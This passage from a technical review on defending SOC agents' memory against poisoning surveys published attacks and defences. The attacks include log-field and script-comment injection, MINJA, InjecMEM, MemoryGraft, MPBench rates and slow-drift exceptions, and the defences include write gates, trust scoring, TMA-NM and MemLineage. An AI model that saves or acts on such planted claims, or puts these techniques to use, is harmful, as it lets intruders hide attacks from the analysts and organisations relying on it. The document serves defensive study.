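AgenticCyOps, the design by Mitra and colleagues, combines a separate memory service with access divided by SOC phase. Its central host, a SOAR platform (software that connects security tools and runs response workflows), divides each incident into tasks for four agents. Monitor triages alerts, Analyze investigates, Admin contains the attack and repairs the damage, and Report writes up the case and proposes improvements. Each agent gets only the tools for its phase, so Monitor can query sensors on the company's machines but cannot change user accounts. A validation step checks the work in each phase, and failed checks go to a human analyst.

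The organisation's memory has 12 stores, including case files, detection rules, an asset inventory and reports on past incidents. A memory management agent handles every request, and each of the four phase agents can reach only four stores. Changes to detection rules, incident reports and policies go through the Report agent's "improvement loop", which checks them against policy and past records before saving them. Mitra and colleagues call this a single auditable write path, but their full list of connections also includes filtered writes by the other three agents. The Analyze agent, for example, can add to the case files and to a repository of known threats. A SOC adopting the design should decide whether those filtered writes need the same review.

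The division also affects what agents can learn. The Monitor agent can read detection rules but not case files or incident reports, so it would not see the closed svc-backup ticket. For Monitor to use the exception, either the Report agent would have to turn it into a detection rule or the SOC would have to give Monitor access to a store of approved exceptions.

Mitra and colleagues traced four possible attacks through the design.

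| Attack | How it proceeds | Where the design intervenes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool redirection | Hostile text in an alert leads Monitor to request a change in account privileges. The attacker then reaches the Admin tools. | The host rejects the request because Monitor has no access to the account tools. | An attacker could compromise the host. |
| Memory poisoning | A compromised Analyze agent saves a false root cause. Admin reads it and makes the wrong repair, so the attacker stays in. | A write filter compares the root cause with the incident evidence. | An attacker could poison the policy store. |
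| Forged tool response | An attacker intercepts a tool's response and replaces it with an instruction to delete a firewall rule. | Signature checks detect the forgery, and destructive actions need agreement from several agents. | The connection protocol itself could have a flaw. |
| Poisoned indicators for partners | The Report agent leaks incident data and sends false threat indicators to a sharing network. Partner organisations import them and get a flood of false alerts. | Report sees only incident summaries and can share only approved types of indicator. | The design cannot make partners check what they import. |

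They conclude that the design stops the first three attacks within two steps and only partly blocks the fourth. But the defence against memory poisoning depends on sound evidence. If the attacker also wrote the log entries that the filter uses for comparison, the false root cause may match them. An indicator in an approved format can also be false, so a SOC has to check the shared indicators it receives, whatever safeguards the sender has.

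Mitra and colleagues define a trust boundary as a place where one component accepts input from another without independent verification. Their main numerical result is that AgenticCyOps reduces the number of trust boundaries from 200 to 56, each with at least one check. The count is 200 when all four agents can reach every tool, store and other agent. Links from agents to memory fall from 48 (four agents times 12 stores) to 16.

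Most of this reduction comes directly from giving each agent fewer tools and stores, so a SOC that already restricts its agents would gain less. The count also treats every link as equally dangerous and leaves out the host and the memory management agent, which the whole design relies on.

Mitra and colleagues did not attack a working system or measure how much delay the checks add. They acknowledge that the central host is a single point of failure and that a compromised validator or poisoned policy store could undermine the checks. The design is a useful starting point for dividing access, but the 72% reduction in boundaries does not show how many attacks it would stop.

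### A case memory built on existing logs

*Giving an AI SOC a Memory*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a much smaller design. One language model plays eight analyst roles, and a person must approve any action on a real system. The software already logged each human approval and each verdict, including the verdict's reasons and evidence. The memory is an index of those logs with search functions. Agents don't write separate memory entries, so an attacker has no extra route into the store, but a wrong verdict in the log can still become a precedent.

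The index finds earlier cases by exact matches on details such as a file hash, domain, IP address or named attacker, without using embeddings. It then gives the earlier verdict and reasoning to the model, which decides whether they are relevant. If a manager asks why an agent isolated a server, the system retrieves the reasons logged at the time, because a model asked to explain the decision afterwards might invent more convincing reasons.

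The practitioner can switch the use of past cases on and off and compare the results on more than 32,000 old tickets, each labelled by whether a person escalated it. The post gives no results from this comparison. It describes a single index for all roles, without the division of access in AgenticCyOps.

Exact matching would only partly help with svc-backup. An intruder's script would have a different hash from the backup script, so a search by hash would not return the Tuesday case. But if both alerts include FILE-07's IP address, the index will return that case anyway, and the model has to detect that the scripts differ. With the structured record, ordinary software can require the account, host, hash and hours all to match before passing the exception to the agent.

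## How false or hostile content gets into the memory

A match on every field is reassuring only if the record is true. An intruder who wants to run PowerShell unnoticed under svc-backup can try to change that record or get the SOC to write a new one. The direct way is to edit the database, but most published attacks need far less access because the agent or an analyst writes the record.

### Where hostile material enters a SOC

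Anyone who contacts a server supplies some of the text in its log. If an attacker types a sentence in place of a username, the server refuses the login but may still record the sentence. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of prompt injection against SOC assistants, lists attempted usernames among the fields that attackers control, along with web addresses, DNS queries and user agents (the text a browser sends to identify itself). It recommends that SOC assistants treat raw log content as adversarial input.

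Several researchers have misled security tools this way. Neaves (2025), in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, looked at agents that read logs from a SIEM, the software a SOC uses to collect and search its logs. He found that text in the logs could lead the agents to change the details of an attack, hide it, or invent events to distract the analysts. In a follow-up, LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, he revealed that one of the vendors was Microsoft, which had decided that the issue did not need immediate servicing. Nakajima (2026), in slides for Black Hat Asia, cites reported success with comments inside PowerShell scripts that tell an AI summariser to ignore malicious logs. If the company records the text of every script that runs on FILE-07, an intruder could get such a comment to the agent by running a script that contains it.

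The same weakness affects agents that run servers. *When AIOps become "AI oops"* (USENIX Security 2026, as listed in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, 2026) attacked these agents through telemetry, the logs and measurements that systems produce about themselves. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), specially written requests left misleading telemetry that led the agents to compromise their own clusters.

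How often such text works depends heavily on the model. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging agents. In the "active" version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed none of the commands, while Llama 3.3 70B executed them in 86.2% of trials. When told not to carry out fixes, Llama still executed them in 30.0% of trials. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, tested a SOC summariser on five open-source models, and the attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs (362 of 2,250). Both tests cover a single session, so they do not show how often hostile text ends up in a memory.

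The text must also get from the server to the agent. AI Village lists a poster from the DEF CON 34 hacking conference that catalogues which attacker-controlled fields get through a production SIEM. A SOC can check its own pipeline by putting a harmless marker in each field and looking for it in the agent's context window.

A single ticket may contain the analyst's conclusions, output from tools, a message from an employee and a quoted phishing email. When the agent later retrieves the ticket, all of it may look like the SOC's own knowledge. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls the mixing of untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. In IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint lists support tickets among the ways into an agent's memory, along with email footers, chat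 messages, PDFs with hidden text and knowledge-base articles.

Threat feeds are regularly updated lists of malicious addresses, domains and file hashes, often accompanied by written reports. A false entry could lead an agent to block a legitimate supplier. The written reports give an attacker more ways to mislead the agent. For example, a report can describe a malicious tool as a normal administrative program, and an agent that saves this description may dismiss alerts about the tool.

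Analyst feedback is an especially useful route for intruders because SOCs want their agents to learn from it. An intruder who steals an analyst's account can mark an alert as expected activity and give a plausible reason. The resulting entry correctly names the account, even though the analyst didn't write it. An intruder may also be able to plant false feedback without the account, by deceiving the analyst. In the FILE-07 case, the analyst called the storage team herself, but an intruder could have called her first and claimed to be the engineer on duty.

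Finally, an agent can reach a false conclusion from evidence that an attacker has arranged. An attacker might name a script after the backup job and run it during the backup window. The script contains no instructions for the agent, and every log line is accurate, but the agent may conclude that the backup is running and save that to memory.

### How a piece of text becomes an entry

Reading hostile text does lasting harm only if something causes the agent to save it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what decides the content.

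An agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, whether from the analyst or from a line in a log. It may follow a standing policy to save anything relevant, set in its system prompt (the developer's instructions for every session). The software may summarize a long session when the context window fills up or the session ends. Or the agent may turn a task it has just completed into a reusable skill.

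The svc-backup exception could enter the memory through any of these channels. The analyst could ask the agent to save it, the agent could save it after deciding it is relevant, a summary of the night's work could include it, or the agent could build it into a triage skill.

Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine weaknesses in the model, the prompts and the surrounding software.

| Where | Weakness | What an attacker gains |
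|---|---|---|
| Model | It does not reliably separate instructions from data. | A sentence in a log can work as a command to remember. |
| Model | It loses track of which source made a claim. | An email can carry as much weight as the analyst. |
| System prompt | The rules for saving are vague. | A false claim qualifies if it looks relevant. |
| Compaction prompt | It does not ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. | Hostile text can survive in the summary. |
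| Software | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store. | Whatever the model selects becomes an entry. |
| Software | All sources share one context window. | One hostile document can influence what the agent saves about the whole case. |
| Software | Long inputs can trigger compaction. | The attacker can make the agent summarise while the hostile text is still present. |
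| Software | Nothing checks a new skill. | A harmful step can become part of a procedure. |
| Software | The agent revises its skills after using them. | Each run without an error makes the harmful step look more reliable. |

A SOC can write a stricter saving policy in an afternoon, but it has no way to make the model reliably separate instructions from data.

### What the MPBench tests found

Dash and colleagues also built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks in six classes. They ran it on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each test, the agent carries out an ordinary task that involves a hostile document, email, web page or tool output. The testers then look for the attacker's claim in the agent's memory. If it is there, they start a new session, ask a related question and check whether the claim affects the agent's response.

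Each of the last two columns in the table below gives three percentages: how often the agent saved the claim, how often a saved claim affected the later session, and the product of the two, which estimates how often the whole attack worked. The SOC routes are a judgement about where each attack would fit, since MPBench did not test security agents.

| Attack class | Likely SOC routes | OpenClaw | Hermes |
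|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command: the text tells the agent to remember something. | Log fields, emails, file names | 18% / 44% / 8% | 43% / 86% / 37% |
| Conditional command: the text tells the agent to save something when the user gives a common reply such as "yes". | Emails and tickets that an analyst discusses with the agent | 68% / 14% / 9% | 76% / 93% / 70% |
| Repetition before compaction: the text repeats a claim until the summary treats it as important. | Logs, long tickets | 45% / 11% / 5% | 85% / 70% / 59% |
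| Plausible fact: the text makes a false statement that fits the saving policy. | Tickets, threat reports | 8% / 6% / 0.5% | 65% / 42% / 27% |
| False precedent: the text describes a past success that never happened. | Case archives, runbooks | 32% / 12% / 4% | 73% / 35% / 26% |
| Harmful skill: a task leads the agent to save a procedure with a harmful step. | The agent's own investigations | Not applicable | 58% / 62% / 36% |

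The two agents use the same model, so the large difference between them must come from the software and prompts around it. Hermes has a looser saving policy and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. This suggests that a SOC needs much stricter control over what enters a memory if that memory is automatically included in every investigation.

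Plausible facts succeed far less often than explicit commands against OpenClaw, but the gap is smaller for Hermes. Plausible facts, false precedents and harmful skills contain no obvious instruction for a filter to find, and the injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of them.

MPBench does not test attackers who can act as users, such as someone with a stolen analyst account, or agents whose memory is shared by several users. Both situations are common in SOCs. Many of its test cases also place the hostile text directly in the context window, labelled as coming from outside. A SOC agent that pulls unlabelled text from a log platform might do better or worse.

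### The access that different attacks need

AgentPoison, published in 2024, is an earlier attack. According to *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker edits the agent's database to add malicious records, along with a trigger that makes the search return them. The attack assumes that the database does not change and that the attacker knows how its embeddings work. In a SOC, someone with that much access could more easily alter the exceptions directly.

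MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), only requires the attacker to be able to ask the agent questions. The attacker asks a normal question and adds text that leads the agent through intermediate reasoning steps to the conclusion the attacker wants. The attacker gradually shortens the added text in later queries, so the agent ends up storing records that link the normal question to the false conclusion without the text that first produced it. The agent can then retrieve these records when another user asks a similar question.

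TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports MINJA success rates above 95% for planting records and above 70% for the attack itself, though a later paper notes that the conditions were idealised. The attack would be well suited to targeting a SOC that lets employees or clients query an agent whose memory the analysts also use. It would be harder where only the SOC can query the agent.

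*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that requires no conversation with the agent. The attacker supplies a document, such as a README file, containing invented records of successful tasks. The records recommend dangerous shortcuts, such as skipping validation, and describe them as safe. The document also contains code that builds a memory from these records when the agent runs it.

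In Srivastava and He's test, 10 of the 110 records in the memory were malicious. Across 12 ordinary queries, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved were malicious, partly because the agent combined the results of a keyword search and an embedding search, so a malicious record needed to rank well in only one of them. They did not measure how often the agent acted on the malicious advice, and their attack depends on an agent that runs code it finds in documentation. A SOC can block that route by preventing its agent from running such code, but false case records could still enter through a ticket archive.

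InjecMEM, an attack by Tian and colleagues, requires only one interaction with the agent, but the attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The planted text has two parts. One contains many words related to a topic, so that the agent retrieves the entry when it is later asked about that topic. The other is a short string that the attacker optimises by computer to make the model give the desired answer, even when the string is deep in a long prompt beside other memories.

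The attacker needs the model's weights, so they can't attack a closed commercial model directly, but many organisations run open-weight models that anyone can download. Fine-tuning such a model offers little protection. When the agent retrieved a string built for one open model, the attack worked in 78.4% of cases, and in 75.6% after the researchers fine-tuned the model. The attack works best when the memory keeps the original text, as an archive of tickets does, because a summary might remove or break the string.

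*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes the least demanding attack. The attacker controls one document that the assistant reads, but has no knowledge of the model's weights or the memory. To prepare the attack, one language model writes a reusable text template, another explains why failed versions did not work, and the first tries again. The attacker then rewords the false memory to resemble the questions that should trigger it.

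When false memories were meant to change an agent's actions, this method got 97.0% of attempts into the memory with GPT-5.4 and 91.5% with GPT-5.5, but only 6.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In these tests, the assistant controlled its own memory. With a separate memory manager, the rates fell to 61.5%, 46.5% and 5.5%, respectively. The rates also depended strongly on the format in which the model received documents and memory tools, so a SOC cannot rely on a model's score from another product.

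In a later session, the memory returned the false entry in 94–98% of cases when the task was related and 13–18% when it was unrelated. This is a problem for a SOC because its alerts repeat, and an attacker who plants an exception for svc-backup wants the memory to return it for the alert it describes.

### Success rates with different denominators

Published success rates for these attacks are not directly comparable because they count different things. The difference can be large, as with InjecMEM, which Tian and colleagues tested on two memory systems. On MemoryOS, the attack succeeded in 76.6% of cases in which the agent retrieved the planted entry. The agent retrieved it for only 46.5% of questions on the topic, so the attack succeeded for 35.6% of all those questions. On MemGPT, the attack succeeded in 48.6% of cases in which the agent retrieved the entry, and for 18.1% of all questions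 on the topic.

Even the retrieval rate depends on when testers measure it. MemoryOS retrieved the planted entry for 61.4% of the first questions on its topic, but only 35.4% over the first fifty, because newer memories competed with it.

| Study | Rate | What counts as success | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 66.7% | The agent saves the attacker's claim. | All attempts |
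| Srivastava and He | 47.9% | A retrieved record is malicious. | All retrieved records |
| Tian and colleagues, MemoryOS | 76.6% | The agent gives the attacker's answer. | Questions for which it retrieved the planted entry |
| Tian and colleagues, MemoryOS | 35.6% | The agent gives the attacker's answer. | All questions on the topic |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, agent actions | 60–89%, depending on the model | The agent acts as the attacker intended. | Later related tasks with the false memory in context |
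| Pulipaka and colleagues, agent actions | 3–66%, depending on the model | The agent acts as the attacker intended. | Whole attacks followed by a related task |

Denominators can also change between versions of the same paper. In the full version of *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues give the 60–89% as a share of successful retrievals, but the conference abstract gives it as a share of successful injections, which would include false memories that the assistant saved but never retrieved.

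In the paper's test on live products, the attack planted the false memory in Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers had chosen these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that such attacks carry over to the live product. It doesn't estimate how often a new attack would work, so it doesn't contradict the model's low rates elsewhere.

A SOC should measure the share of all poisoning attempts that led the agent to close a real attack. Separate counts of how often the planted content was saved, retrieved and used also help show which safeguard failed.

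### Exceptions that were true when written

All five attacks put something false or malicious into the memory. An intruder can also create a useful exception out of true events.

Suppose someone has stolen the svc-backup password. At 04:15, they run a PowerShell script on FILE-07 that only lists the free disk space. An alert fires, the agent finds no damage, and an analyst closes the case as harmless. The intruder does the same every night for a week. The agent then saves an exception stating that svc-backup's 04:15 disk space check on FILE-07 is harmless. On the eighth night, the intruder uses the same account at the same hour to copy the company's files.

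The exception was correct when the agent wrote it. It traces back to real logs and honest verdicts, and it contains no injected instruction for a filter to catch. Comparing the entry with the evidence would confirm it. The mistake was to assume that somebody had authorised the activity because it had done no harm. A call to the storage team on the first night would have revealed that nobody had scheduled a disk check.

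The script hash in the structured record would help here, since the script that copies the files would not match it.

An attacker outside the network can try a version of this without stealing anything, by probing the company's login page from the same group of addresses every night until the SOC records them as background noise. When the attacker starts using stolen passwords from those addresses, the agent already has a reason to ignore that traffic.

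Rubinstein and colleagues examined gradual poisoning as early as 2009, in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. An agent's memory also contains written precedents. Xiong and colleagues measured a tendency in agents to repeat past cases, so each closure could make the next one more likely.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. One of the four attack types, a gradual one called "slow drift", could escape tests that examined only individual steps until its effects appeared in later interactions. This supports checking how exceptions develop over time, but it doesn't show how often a SOC agent would accept a series of harmless events as a precedent.

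This method is risky for an intruder who is already inside, because they have to set off alerts on purpose, and any of those alerts could lead a careful analyst to the stolen password. The method therefore suits a patient intruder better than one who plans to encrypt the company's files the same night.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning in everyday use comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open an AI assistant with a ready-made prompt. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic.

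All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. The researchers counted attempts, not successes, and the effect varied between assistants and over time. One prompt asked the assistant to summarise a security vendor's PDF and remember the vendor as an authority on security topics. If a SOC analyst clicked such a button while researching an attack, the assistant could give that vendor's claims extra weight in later investigations.

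Cisco researchers disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. Habler told Help Net Security that a single poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. The weakness has since been fixed, and the attack is known only as a researchers' demonstration.

None of these cases involved the long-term memory of a SOC agent. Microsoft's findings concern general assistants, and MemoryTrap concerns a programming tool. The log attacks that Neaves and Nakajima describe did target SOC tools, but they changed what a tool reported about the logs it was reading and did not plant a memory entry for later use.

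None of these cases involves a SOC memory, but that is only mildly reassuring. Nie and colleagues found that few security agents write their own results to memory, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack would also be hard to notice, since its visible result would be an alert that the agent had closed as harmless.

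## Deciding what may be written

In the agents that Dash and colleagues studied, entries went into the store unchecked once the model decided to save them. A write gate checks each entry before it is stored. It only works if agents cannot bypass it, so they should have permission to propose entries but not to write to the store. Ordinary software outside the model should run the gate and log every decision.

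### From proposal to entry

1. Authenticate the source. The software records the channel through which the content arrived, such as an analyst's signed-in session, the job scheduler, the log platform or an email. It takes this from the connection and never from the text, because anyone can type "confirmed by the storage team" into a log field. If the agent combined several sources, the proposal lists them all.

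2. Separate facts from instructions. "The backup starts at 02:00" is a fact, which someone can check. "Close alerts about the backup" is an instruction, and the gate should refuse any instruction that comes from a log, an email or a web page. Agents can blur the two without an attacker's help. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which the software that writes memories recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in runs without an attack.

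3. Check the claim against the original evidence. The reviewer or the software opens the log lines, the ticket or the job definition instead of trusting the agent's summary of them. For an exception, the evidence must show that the activity happened and that someone entitled to authorise it did so. Logs can usually prove only that it happened.

4. Look for conflicts with existing entries. The software searches for entries about the same account, host or file. If the new claim contradicts an old one, a person should look at both, since either could be false or out of date. This search has to run before any filter for duplicates, or the filter may discard a correction, as it could in MemClaw.

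5. Set the scope and expiry date. An entry should cover only the accounts, hosts and hours that its evidence covers. One night's logs from one server cannot support a statement about service accounts in general.

6. Admit the entry, quarantine it or send it to a person. Quarantine is a holding area that agents cannot search. It suits proposals with a blank field or an unresolved conflict. The software can admit minor entries by itself, such as a link from FILE-07 to its old tickets, but a person should approve any entry that could hide an attack or change how the SOC responds to one.

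### What a screen can see in the text

Some memory products screen the text of proposals for signs of an attack. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the screen in Aegis, an open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi's company makes. The screen has four stages: checks on length and format, a search for passwords and personal data, fixed rules for typical injection phrases, and a language model that classifies the text.

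With all four stages on, the screen caught 83.2% of attacks hidden in tool output. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, while two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of them. A false-positive rate that high would be a serious problem in a SOC, where legitimate notes constantly mention injected commands, bypassed controls and stolen passwords.

Karunanidhi then tried plain false statements. In one short, ordinary exchange, a user asks how many playlists they have and the assistant gives the wrong number. The screen blocked none of the 360 false entries. They made up about 1.2% of the memory, yet the assistant's share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

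A better classifier would probably not have helped, because the text contained no command, trigger or odd phrasing. Its only fault was a wrong number, which the screen could detect only if it had the right number from another source. Similarly, a screen has to check the job definition to confirm that svc-backup runs a backup on FILE-07 at 02:00, because the wording alone can't show whether this is true.

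Screening is still useful for detecting things such as hidden commands and pasted passwords. The results also depend on the test material. Before the language model stage, Aegis's search for passwords and personal data caught 62% of the attacks in tool output, and its rules for injection phrases caught no others.

### Why a penalty for untrusted sources can backfire

If the gate cannot recognise a false statement, the memory could admit it and give it less weight later. Aegis does this by ranking entries with a sum of several terms, of which two matter here:

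score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust in the source)

The trust value is 0.7 for internal sources and 0 for untrusted ones. An internal entry therefore ranks above an untrusted one as long as the untrusted entry's similarity advantage is less than 0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight. With the product's default trust weight of 0.15 and similarity weight of 0.60, that margin is 0.175. The false statements exceeded it, with an advantage of 0.32, because they reused the wording of the questions. Accuracy under attack was 31.7% with the default penalty and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

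Karunanidhi raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, but the penalty was now so large that untrusted entries, true or false, almost never appeared in the results. In a further test with no attack, where the correct answers had arrived through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the memory did not return the evidence for any of the 120 questions.

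A SOC is closer to that last test than an office assistant is, because much of its best evidence comes from logs, emails and files that attackers can write to. A heavy penalty would therefore hide records that an investigator needs. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of search results that untrusted entries may fill, but has not built or tested this. The attacker in these experiments made only one attempt and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

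### Asking a model how far to trust an entry

Another approach gives each proposal a trust score and admits it only if the score is above a threshold. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers questions about health records. They first repeated MINJA, the attack that plants entries by asking the agent questions. The attacker's goal was to make the agent return one patient's data when a user asked about another.

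With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates dropped to about 7% and 0%. The agent retrieved three entries for each question, and legitimate entries often filled those places. When it retrieved ten, the rates rose to 38% and 27%.

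This is encouraging for a SOC with many verified records, but the protection depends on having records about the same subject, and a server deployed last week has none. The experiment also covered one pair of patients and selected entries by spelling similarity, so the rates are weak evidence of how a large store with embedding search would perform.

Sunil and colleagues then added a defence that gave each proposed entry a score between 0 and 1. The score combined a guard model's assessment of safety and relevance with checks for dangerous code, known attack phrases and wrong answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, all 23 proposals scored 0.4 or less, and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system admitted 82 of 151 proposals. All 82 scored 1.0, and 54 of them were poisoned.

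Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones in the second run, because they all had the same score. The defence could also check answers against the correct ones in the dataset, which a SOC would not have.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) used a language model to score entries for maliciousness and tested thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient. The threshold that stopped every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed all legitimate actions let 25.9% of the attacks succeed. Because disguised attacks and honest notes read alike, Louck proposes judging entries by their origin instead.

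### How untrusted text gains authority

Recording an entry's source is harder than it looks, because the source can be lost while the claim remains. Louck calls this laundering and describes three ways it happens.

An agent can make an untrusted claim look trustworthy by summarising it. Suppose an intruder's script on FILE-07 contains a comment saying that the storage team approved it. The agent reads the comment and writes in its own notes that svc-backup runs an approved script. The note now lists the agent as its author and doesn't show that the claim came from the intruder's comment.

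A trusted tool can also pass on the intruder's claim. For example, the intruder emails the help desk, the ticket system files the email, and an agent later retrieves the text from the ticket system. The intruder still wrote that text, even though the connection is genuine and the tool works correctly.

The third route is faked corroboration. The intruder puts the same claim in a log field, an email and a file name, and the agent counts them as three sources that agree.

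Louck's defence, TMA-NM, fixes an entry's authority when the system writes it, and uses four mechanisms to maintain that authority. Content from outside may not justify an action, an agent's own notes may inform an action but not authorise it, and entries from users or trusted tools may support one.

The monitoring software identifies the origin of content by the authenticated channel it arrived through. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, so a summary has no more authority than the least trusted text that went into it. Likewise, if untrusted data goes into a tool call, the result is untrusted. An untrusted claim can support an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if a user authorises that exact action with a single-use token. The software records its decisions in a log where each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering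 is detectable.

Louck tested TMA-NM and several other types of defence on eight language models. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as a payment or a transfer of data.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of which entries each entry came from | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

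TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts of each kind, which puts the true success rate below about 2% for attacks like these. It also allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation, and required a user's approval for those that rested on an unconfirmed outside claim. When Louck removed the rule about origin, attacks succeeded as often as they did without any defence. Removing the route for confirmation stopped no additional attacks and reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

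Louck also used a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a simplified system. It examined all 3,270 reachable states of a memory with three slots and up to two sessions, and found none in which an untrusted entry caused an action without the required confirmation. Extending this result to memories of any size relies partly on an argument that no program has checked.

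### What the guarantee leaves to the SOC

All of this assumes that the origin labels are correct. A SOC could easily mislabel the output of a log platform as trusted, because the platform is a company system with an authenticated connection and the agent's query to it may contain nothing hostile. But attackers wrote part of what the platform returns, so the SOC should label log content as untrusted, however secure the connection is. The job scheduler can count as trusted if only authorised staff can change it.

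The two confirming sources must also be independent. Louck requires separate identities, separate administrators and no shared data source. When an attacker controlled two sources in the same administrative domain, a simple count of confirmations let 67% of attacks through, while a check for shared domains stopped them all. When the two compromised sources were independent, 67% of attacks also got through, but requiring a third confirmation stopped them.

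TMA-NM also has a more basic gap in what it counts as an action. It controls actions with consequences but not ordinary answers, so a false memory can still bias what the agent writes. Closing an alert may look like an ordinary answer because the agent only gives a verdict, but it is the result an intruder wants from a poisoned exception. A SOC that adopts this design has to list closure as a controlled action. Otherwise the guarantee will cover isolating FILE-07 but not closing the alert.

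A correct origin label does not show whether a claim is true. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared origin with truth. With one family of closed models, a rule that traced proposed entries to false sources correctly flagged 405 false claims, but it also flagged 839 proposals that asserted nothing false, including hedged statements that merely cited those sources. The gate therefore needs both the label and the check against evidence.

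### Signed entries and family trees

In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), each person, agent or tool that may write to the memory signs its entries with its own secret key. The system rejects entries with a missing or invalid signature and keeps a log that nobody can alter without being detected.

A signature proves who wrote an entry but not where its content came from, and an agent will sign a summary of an intruder's email like any other note. MemLineage therefore also records each entry's parents, the earlier entries that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that measures the parent's influence. If the weight exceeds a set threshold, the new entry inherits the parent's label. When labels differ, it keeps the least trusted one. Before a sensitive action, the system checks the labels of the entries that influenced it and can refuse,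 ask a user or replace a suspicious value with one from a trusted source.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries as long as every link stays above the threshold. That condition is hard to meet. In one of their examples, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link's weight is then 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.30, so the untrusted label disappears at that step.

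If no parent's link is strong enough, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted by default, which is risky. Ouyang and Hou show that an attack can get through if the agent fails to record the untrusted parent, if trusted material dilutes that parent's apparent influence, or if the chain of summaries is long enough.

A SOC can avoid most of this by giving full weight to every entry that was in the context window. More entries will then carry an untrusted label, but that is appropriate for notes based on logs. The SOC should also refuse sensitive actions that rest on an entry with no recorded parents. In Ouyang and Hou's analysis, this stricter rule blocked one of four harmless tasks, the one in which a user had saved an instruction directly. A fresh confirmation from the user would solve that.

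MemLineage's main test used a fixed script in place of a live model. Signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and the full design stopped all three. This confirms that the rules work as written but does not estimate how often they would fail in use. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's tool call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

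The 47% that Louck reports for this kind of defence is consistent with these results. Louck's version also trusted entries of unclear origin, the weakness that Ouyang and Hou acknowledge. When Louck reversed that default in a smaller test, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%. However, attacks echoed by a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the stricter default blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin. A SOC that uses derivation records therefore also needs Louck's rule for tools.

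Signing memory entries adds too little delay to justify skipping it. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, writing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model.

### Which entries need a person

Authentication and derivation records cannot show whether an honest analyst made a mistake or whether a rule suits the business, so some entries need a person's approval even if they pass every automatic check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that the effort spent verifying a memory should depend on the action it will support. The same principle helps when deciding what may be written to memory, since four kinds of entry can do unusual damage.

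| Entry | What a false one could cause | What the reviewer should check | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Agents close alerts about a real attack. | The job definition, the approved script and who authorised the activity | An analyst who did not close the original case |
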